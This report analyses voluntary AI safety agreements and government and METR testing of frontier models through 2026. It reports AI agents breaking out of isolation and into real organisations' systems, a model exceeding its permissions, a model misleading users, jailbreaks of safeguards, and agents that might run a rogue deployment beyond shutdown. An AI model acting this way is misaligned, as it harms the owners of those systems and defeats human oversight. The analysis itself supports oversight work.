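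In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order encouraging developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before a release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). If testers needed three weeks to find a serious flaw, the developer would have nine days to repair it before the planned launch, compared with 69 under the earlier drafts. The order only encourages early access, so developers may offer less than 30 days.

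In September 2026, the administration had still not released its framework for overseeing frontier models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which called on the White House to release it. The signatories argued that Congress needed to see the framework while considering its own rules, and that a system for reviewing models also needs public oversight.

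### The British memoranda

Britain has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). They are not legally binding, and much of their content is economic. The government and the companies agreed to explore the use of AI in public services and science, for example, and OpenAI agreed to look at investing in British data centres. A smaller part covers cooperation with UK AISI on security.

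Google DeepMind also made a research agreement with UK AISI itself. The company promised to share access to its models, data and ideas, and to publish some work jointly with the institute. One research topic is whether people can detect dangerous behaviour by monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The agreement is more specific than a general promise to cooperate, but it concerns research and gives officials no say over the company's products.

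The published memoranda set no date by which a company must submit a model before release, so Anthropic was free to decline in September 2026 when UK AISI wanted to test its latest model. The two sides had to settle the matter by negotiation, as they would have without a memorandum.

Putting investment and safety testing in the same document could weaken or strengthen the testing. A minister who hopes a company will build a data centre in Britain has a reason to keep a dispute with it quiet. But the government is also a large customer and could make testing a condition of its contracts, which would give UK AISI some of the leverage that Parliament has not given it. The memoranda include no such condition.

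### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The newest agreement is also the shortest, with one page of text and one of signatures. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor and Politico, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed it and circulated the draft. The idea came out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president. Zuckerberg then discussed it with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who helped win over the others. Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. The companies had signed by 29 September 2026, the week after the dinner.

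Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Accord, as did President Trump. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the six companies agreed to the text, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. Both have joined other voluntary agreements: they signed the 2023 commitments and the Seoul commitments, and Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI.

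The signatories committed themselves to what they call "four layers of controls and audits". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives much of the wording. Each company will have:

1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems;
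2. an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls separately;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

All the reports go to the board. Nothing in the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government, although the signatories say the arrangement will give the public confidence. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform. The board committee may reduce this problem, because an auditor who answers to independent directors has less to fear from the managers it criticises. American law makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor of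 a company's accounts, but nothing in the four layers specifies who within the company hires the AI auditor.

They also set no level of risk at which a company must stop. A developer with excellent controls could learn from them that its model was very dangerous, report this to the board and still release the model without violating the Accord. Five of the six companies had promised in Seoul not to release such a model, and Nvidia joined those commitments later. The Accord does not repeat that promise, but it does not cancel it either.

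It is unclear how much the companies will have to change. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the practices were already in place at the companies that signed. But she also notes that in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's model got round a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. An outside auditor might have found that weakness beforehand, so the third layer could add something even at a company that already has the first.

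The Accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December 2026, the six companies agreed on one with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from a White House statement.

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
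| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public its plan and schedule for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check whether it is keeping to the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

The last row has the weakest wording. The companies agreed to hire an auditor but only "will aim to" hold the board meeting, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The audit itself has no deadline, so a company could meet all five deadlines before its auditor had tested any controls. The auditors may also be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check, and each company writes its own minimum standards.

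### The same questions put to each text

| Agreement | What the developer hands over | Who may publish | Can the government block a release? | Penalty in the text | How a party leaves | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Information about risks; no models | The company reports on its own models | No | None | No procedure; meant to last until regulation replaces them | Yes |
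| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A published safety framework; further detail to home governments "as appropriate" | The company, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets | No; the company promises to stop itself | None | No procedure; a company may change its approach if it explains why | Yes |
| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | Not disclosed | No such power announced | None announced | Not disclosed | Only in summary |
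| British memoranda, 2025 | Research cooperation and information; models under the Google DeepMind research agreement | Joint publication in the Google DeepMind research agreement | No | None | No legal duty to stay | Yes for the main memoranda |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Nothing to the government; auditors report to the board | Not addressed | No | None | No procedure | Yes |

Developers give the government the most under the CAISI agreements, but outsiders cannot read the wording of those agreements. The Seoul commitments contain the most demanding promise, though the developer decides whether it applies. No agreement both requires a developer to stop and lets an outside party decide when it must do so.

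### Quick to agree, with nobody to enforce them

The main defence of voluntary terms is that companies and officials can agree them quickly and change them when they prove wrong. The Accord took days to negotiate, whereas a statute usually takes years and may by then address the wrong dangers. When the signatories wrote that their models must not hack other systems, they were responding to incidents that several of them had disclosed only that summer. CAISI similarly says it drafted its agreements to be flexible enough to respond rapidly to new advances. Voluntary terms can also apply across borders, whereas no single legislature could have bound all the companies that signed in Seoul.

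Zuckerberg defended the Accord to reporters as "a start" that the whole industry could accept. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has argued for slowing down the most advanced development, also called it only a start. The December timetable partly supports their view, since it addressed one of the obvious complaints about the text within ten weeks. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated the signing itself as the achievement and declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

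Critics object that nobody enforces the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). His statement may still give companies some reason to comply. The federal government buys AI systems and controls exports of the chips that run them, so a company that embarrassed Trump by breaking its word could lose a lot. In the earlier rule for when a developer keeps a promise, this raises L, the loss from a breach that somebody notices. But the threat depends on the president's interest in safety, and Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules. The Accord does less to raise p, the chance that somebody notices, because the people best placed to find breaches report to the company's own board.

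The speed of agreement is also a weaker argument than it seems, because companies can agree quickly to practices that most of them already follow, especially when one of them writes the first draft. A promise to delay a profitable model if an outsider said to would have taken longer to negotiate, and some of the six companies might have refused to sign it. Easy revision lets CAISI add a new kind of test, but it also helps whichever side wants to loosen the terms. A developer can use it to raise its own threshold for stopping.

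A more modest defence of voluntary texts is that lawmakers can copy them. The Accord's signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and the companies behind the 2023 commitments expected regulation to replace theirs. If a legislature turns the four layers into law, it will have to decide who appoints the auditor, what standard the auditor applies and who reads the findings, all of which the signatories left open. Outsiders will be able to see in January whether each company has announced its roadmap on time, but until such a law exists, they will learn what the auditors find only if the companies disclose it.

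## What government testing has found and changed

Government testers have found faults that developers missed, and developers have fixed many of them. It is much harder to find a case where a government test changed whether or when a company released a model. When developers delayed, restricted or cancelled prominent releases in 2026, they cited their own tests or view of the risk.

### How a government test runs

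Neither institute can demand access to a model, so testing depends on the developer offering it. The developer also chooses which version to provide. Testers need a model without safeguards to learn how dangerous it could be, and one with safeguards switched on to learn how well they withstand the attacks a criminal would try. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company supplied models with protection ranging from none to full, so that testers could develop an attack on weakly protected models and then refine it against better protected ones.

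Testers can get access to more than the model. Anthropic also gave them details of how its safeguards worked, a record of known faults, and live scores from its filters. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. These advantages, which real attackers don't have, speed up the search for faults. But OpenAI acknowledges in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that they also led UK AISI to some failures that an ordinary attacker would find much harder to reach. The number of faults found this way is therefore a poor guide to how many a real attacker could use.

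The time available for testing varies widely. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. By contrast, it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of November 2026, on only four days that month, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median successful attempt took 15.4 hours, so the institute had to run several at once to fit in 12 attempts. Four days may be enough for a test prepared in advance, but they leave little time to look for unfamiliar faults.

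Testers may also receive a model before the developer has finished training it. One of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Luck could explain the difference, since two equally capable versions would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed. A reassuring test result for an early version may therefore not apply to the model that customers get.

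After the test, the institute reports what it found. The developer's engineers decide which faults are serious, fix those they think worth fixing, and may let the testers attack again. OpenAI and UK AISI went through this cycle repeatedly in 2025.

Government testers publish their findings last, if at all. When the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, they released an overview of the findings in each area and a longer technical report, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. UK AISI still publishes some results in detail, but members of Congress have complained that CAISI no longer does.

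### When testers could not get in early

Before the o1 test, Britain had struggled to get early access to new models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several leading developers had agreed that governments should help test models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given the British institute early access to their next models, and that Anthropic had not given it early access to the models released that March. Google DeepMind was the only leading developer that had allowed anything close to early access. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that the company was working with the institute on how to do pre-release testing, but that it was very difficult in practice.

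Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, labelled "experimental", without a safety report. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring them and that UK AISI was among the outside testers of Gemini 2.5. But TIME reported that the institute had received the model only after the March release.

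Testing after a release can lead to repairs but comes too late to inform the decision to release. Google had a defence, because the Seoul text calls for companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate" and sets no deadline for handing over a model. The "experimental" label also exposed a gap in the wording. If a model counts as released only once the company calls it finished, millions of people could be using it before any promise about releases applies.

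In these cases, and when Anthropic declined a British test in September 2026, the developer did not give testers early access, so the partnership did not reach even level one (disclosure) before release. Such cases seem to be the exception. The AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but that total does not show how many it received before release, or how far in advance.

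### The repairs of 2025

The most detailed accounts of repairs come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both described their work with the two institutes on 12 September 2025.

One concerned ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites and software for its user. CAISI had early access to it and later attacked the released version, finding two security flaws that OpenAI had not known about. CAISI's staff at first thought that other protections would stop attackers from exploiting the flaws, but they then got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

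This is clearly level two, and it is the best evidence in these accounts that a government tester made a difference. OpenAI's own tests had missed the flaws, and the product was already on sale. Somebody else, perhaps an outside researcher hoping for a reward, might have found them later, but customers would have been exposed in the meantime. The repair took about a day of engineering and protected a product OpenAI wanted to sell. A company would fix such flaws whoever reported them, so CAISI's contribution was finding them.

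UK AISI's work on biological misuse was broader. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get round a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change its software, others to change how it enforced its rules, and others to train its filters further. The testers also found settings that let harmful material pass in or out unchecked, and OpenAI corrected some of these.

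By OpenAI's account, UK AISI thought that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. But OpenAI had also run three other testing campaigns on its biological safeguards, totalling more than 5,000 hours, and worked with several other outside groups. UK AISI's work therefore accounts for only part of the improvement, and OpenAI has not published how much.

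Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to detect attempts to get dangerous help from Claude. The testers attacked them on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and kept finding faults afterwards. Several attacks disguised harmful requests so that the filters did not recognise them. One was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. This is probably the largest repair in either company's account, because a redesign takes more work than a patch and can stop related attacks that nobody has tried yet. Anthropic does not say what the redesign cost or how long it took. When it published its account, it was still using one recent attack to improve its safeguards.

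The American and British governments have endorsed these accounts. NIST said the companies had made "concrete security improvements" as a result of CAISI's work, and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. The AI Security Institute also directed readers to the posts. These endorsements make the accounts more credible, because officials knew what their own teams had reported and could have objected if the companies had invented a success. However, the endorsements are not independent measurements of how much safer the products became.

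The accounts also don't give the share of reported faults that developers fixed. If one developer fixed 14 of 15 faults, and another fixed 14 of 40 and left the difficult ones alone, both could publish the same 14 successes. To tell them apart, a reader would need the total number of reports, how serious each fault was and how long it stayed open. OpenAI comes closest by reporting a total of more than a dozen, but it says only that "some" led to each kind of change. Security teams have good reasons to keep unrepaired faults secret, but they could publish totals by severity without helping attackers.

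### A filter built with nuclear secrets

Governments can also contribute knowledge that a company could not lawfully obtain. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, knows which details would help somebody build a weapon. Most of those details are secret, so Anthropic's engineers don't have access to them, though they know how to train a filter.

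The two worked with the Department of Energy's laboratories on a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about power stations. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. It was already using the classifier on real conversations with Claude, where early data suggested it worked well, and planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

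Anthropic might well have built a nuclear filter alone, but without officials' help it would have had to guess at some of what the filter should catch. It is therefore easier to believe that the NNSA improved the result than that a tester found a fault slightly sooner than the company would have. On the scale of constraint, the filter is closest to level two, although it added a new safeguard rather than repairing an existing one. It also had little effect on Anthropic's business, since hardly any paying customers want help with a nuclear weapon. Anthropic presents the project as a model for other areas of national security, and the approach should work best where dangerous requests are similarly rare and of little commercial value. A filter for hacking is harder to build, because the security staff who defend a network need many of the same answers as the people attacking it.

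### GPT-6 Astra and the Zero Energy test

In December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network to date. Earlier simulations had included a weak route for the model to find, but this one deliberately included none. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so on all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

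The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the products that customers use. No security staff defended the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. A real company with alert defenders would be harder to attack without being noticed. Still, the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the test shows only that the models can do at least this much.

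UK AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra and is pausing some internal work on the model |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" and says it has delayed parts of its development and release |
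| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 10–13 November | UK AISI tests a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 17 November | OpenAI publishes its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated "Critical" |
| 1 December | UK AISI publishes the Zero Energy results |

OpenAI reached its first "Critical" rating through its own work. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the August warning to internal evaluations and expert assessments. The company promised then that "relevant government agencies" would test the model, but it had already begun pausing work that did not meet its new security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a delay of several weeks while the company strengthened its protections. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it held back some larger training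 runs until late August. OpenAI attributes these level-three events to its own tests and accident.

The British results were published nearly three months after the September release, so they could not have affected it. The testing could have affected the November release, because UK AISI finished four days before OpenAI published its safety report and may have told the company what it had found. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had then launched the model with tighter safeguards on the riskier kinds of cybersecurity help and stricter vetting of people who wanted wider access. This timing is only weak evidence that the test had an effect. The institute had tested the model with its cyber safeguards off, so almost any public version would have had tighter ones. OpenAI had also announced in September that only selected users would get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. On this evidence,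 the Zero Energy case reaches level one, with a possible but unproven effect on the safeguards.

The test did give outsiders a check on OpenAI's judgement. A model counts as "Critical" if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Much of what OpenAI published in September bore on the first condition, such as Astra's success in breaking out of a protected web browser. Zero Energy provided independent evidence on the second. The British government's NCSC also used the results to urge organisations to reassess their defences, so a test can be useful to the public even if it changes nothing at the developer.

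OpenAI had already chosen its most severe rating, so the case cannot show what happens when an institute and a developer disagree. UK AISI would put more pressure on a company by publishing evidence for a "Critical" rating while the company was still selling the model under a lower one.

UK AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its permissions in a minority of cases in simulated tasks, even when the testers had made the limits explicit, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI released the model widely, with monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes that monitoring to the company's experience of using the model internally, so it is not good evidence that the institute's testing prompted a fix.

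### Who decided to hold models back

UK AISI had found Claude Mythos Preview unusually good at hacking, but Anthropic, not the government, decided to restrict the model's release in April 2026. Anthropic cited the cybersecurity risk and limited access to critical industry partners, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

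A comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 suggests that the British results did not determine who could use a model. On UK AISI's hardest set of hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete The Last Ones. Yet OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to its ordinary customers, while Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview. The two companies may have had different safeguards, or different evidence about what their models could do outside the tests, but each made its own decision. Mythos Preview therefore belongs at level three because of what Anthropic did, but public evidence does not show that a government partner caused that restraint.

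OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. *OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues* (Kitson, 2026) adds that it sometimes misled users about what it was doing or acted without their approval. The standards were OpenAI's own, and the explanation came from its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. For that one model, the decision comes close to level four, but work on the Astra line continued, so OpenAI gave up less than it would have by abandoning the whole project.

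Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 followed the same pattern. Outsiders may have influenced some of these decisions privately. A government tester's warning could also lead a company to repeat its own tests and then cite only those. But companies have been quick to credit the institutes with fixes and have not credited them with delays, which is some evidence that the institutes played a smaller part in the delays.

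The cancellation also suggests that companies can give up a product without outside pressure. OpenAI accepted a visible commercial setback that no law or agreement required. A careful developer may do this because a dishonest model would drive customers away, or because its staff think the release would be wrong. Neither reason gives the public much assurance that a less careful developer would do the same, or that the same developer would do so when a rival is ahead.

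Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. Seven weeks later, OpenAI faced a similar decision about GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. It released the model, and British officials, who had just finished testing it, had no power to prevent the release.

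## What outside reviews and investigations have changed

Independent evaluators have led Anthropic to correct several of its written safety claims, and an investigation at OpenAI gave the public a detailed account of how the company's agents came to attack Hugging Face. Examples of a developer changing how it trains, tests or releases its models because an evaluator objected are much harder to find. The best example of a change in conduct began in August 2026, before the evaluators had started work, when Anthropic was collecting records for METR and discovered that one of its models had broken into real computer systems seven months earlier.

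### How METR reviews a risk report

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and presents its evidence. The first report appeared in October 2025 and covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that help bring about a later catastrophe. For example, a model might secretly spoil the company's safety research. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the exercise as practice for duties that Anthropic might later take on under its safety framework. Anthropic published the report with a review by METR.

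METR began in August 2025 with an unredacted draft and a critique by another team at Anthropic. It then asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on. Several concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out while still acting on them, and people who monitor its reasoning will be falsely reassured.

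Anthropic revised parts of its sabotage risk report after METR questioned one of its answers, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The company had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. This is good evidence that METR's question led to the change, because METR recorded the company's answer both before and after asking it. METR had less success in checking the other answers. Anthropic let it interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but METR managed to interview only one before publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

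METR sorts its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to affect the report's main conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't overturn the main conclusion, and a critical one probably would. During the 2025 review, significant issues fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine. METR found no critical issues and agreed that the risk was low.

In early 2026 METR reviewed two versions, about three weeks apart, of a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. After Anthropic's revisions, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, all listed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). One significant issue was that Anthropic's argument dealt mainly with dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), although a model might also pick them up in other stages of training.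 The other was that Anthropic had not specified which capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage, which made its claims hard to test. The revisions improved the argument but did not change the model, which customers had already been using for weeks.

METR dropped or downgraded some objections because of private information from Anthropic, so a falling count of issues does not always mean that the public knows more. For instance, Anthropic told METR about flaws in a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than the published score indicated. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in the report's other experiments.

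### A survey of sixteen employees

The same dispute came up in both of METR's reviews in the spring of 2026. Anthropic wanted to show that Opus 4.6 could not take over its researchers' work, since a model that could might accelerate AI development dangerously. Most of the company's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on surveying 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

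Five had at first answered differently. Three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more doubtful on reflection. In March METR objected that the follow-up might have pressured them, but it accepted that all five had changed their answers.

By the next review, METR had seen the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, and Anthropic had told it that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that 15 employees actually put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear answer. METR had missed this in March, so returning to the same evidence with better access helped.

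The survey's design was a more serious problem than the miscount. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would still have shown unanimous agreement that the model fell short. The heading above the key question also referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months, which may have nudged people towards a low answer.

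METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with the report on that evidence alone. It accepted that the risk was very low based on its own tests and the absence of credible reports, in months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR also prepared an updated review that dropped its objections to the miscount and to the omission of the word "modest", because it expected Anthropic to correct both, but it advised readers to rely on the original review. Anthropic could fix those two points by rewording the report, but it would need a new survey to get the missing answers below 50%.

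### Low risk, for a less reassuring reason

Anthropic made a broader case in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. It claimed, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and to training meant to make the models behave well.

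The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but had little way to check its facts.

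Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk was low, but METR's reason, the models' limited capabilities, is less reassuring than working safeguards, which would keep protecting people as models improved, at least for a time. The protection from limited capabilities ends when someone builds a more capable model, as Anthropic is trying to do.

In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the same report. This time METR had extensive access to non-public data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, here for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

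Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its own work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with that figure, but few readers would have guessed how close it was to two. An outsider could discover this only by comparing the two versions.

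Anthropic had some power over what METR published in every case, but used it very differently.

| METR's review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, written answers, one employee interview | Review before publication | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and veto | Detail in one minor point |
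| May 2026 | Public report, private supplement, survey questions | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| October 2026 | Internal report only | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Internal report and extensive other data | Redaction | Most of the key evidence in a companion study |

The companion study in the last row is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. That worry is legitimate, and the new terms were better than a veto. But readers still had to take METR's conclusions largely on trust, despite its deeper access.

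### What Anthropic changed in practice

METR's effect on Anthropic's documents is well recorded, but there is less evidence of its effect on the company's conduct. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during hacking tests. A month later, it described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

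Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused some riskier training for several weeks. It built a system that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of safety practices. Anthropic says it took these measures in response to the incidents, and it does not attribute any of them to METR's reviews.

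One change does resemble METR's earlier advice. In March METR recommended that Anthropic raise its monitoring of the internal use of Claude Code, its programming agent, from 10% to close to 100%. In August Anthropic said it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other forms of internal work by its most advanced agents. METR's advice may have made this expansion easier to argue for, but the three break-ins would have been a strong reason for it anyway.

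Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure on the chain of thought, but the problem later recurred. In October 2025, after the correction, METR welcomed the steps the company had suggested for avoiding such pressure in future models. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's own checks had found that some training runs had accidentally used the chain of thought because of faulty settings. The company then made a more extensive repair, freezing changes to its training environments for about a month in April, rebuilding the system and adding technical protections against a repeat.

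### One report on four rivals

METR's reviews of Anthropic depend on what the company chooses to write about itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a wider approach that METR tried with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR asked whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without any human's knowledge or permission.

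Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR assessed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not a new model is about to come out. This covers a gap in pre-deployment testing, which can miss models that a company uses internally for months but never prepares for release.

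METR organised its evidence by means (what harmful things the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this limitation to weaken considerably in the following months.

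The companies had no right to approve the public report, which made it more independent than the reviews that Anthropic could veto. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments. However, any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the release of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether any company besides the four that stayed started and dropped out. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR flagged this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

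METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

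The omitted comparisons would have shown which of the four companies monitored its agents worst. Customers, investors and legislators would want to know that, and the company in last place would have a reason to catch up. But METR might well have had fewer participants if it had planned to rank them. The four competitors disclosed things they would normally have kept private, on terms that spared each of them individual embarrassment, so the exercise reached level one on the scale of constraint.

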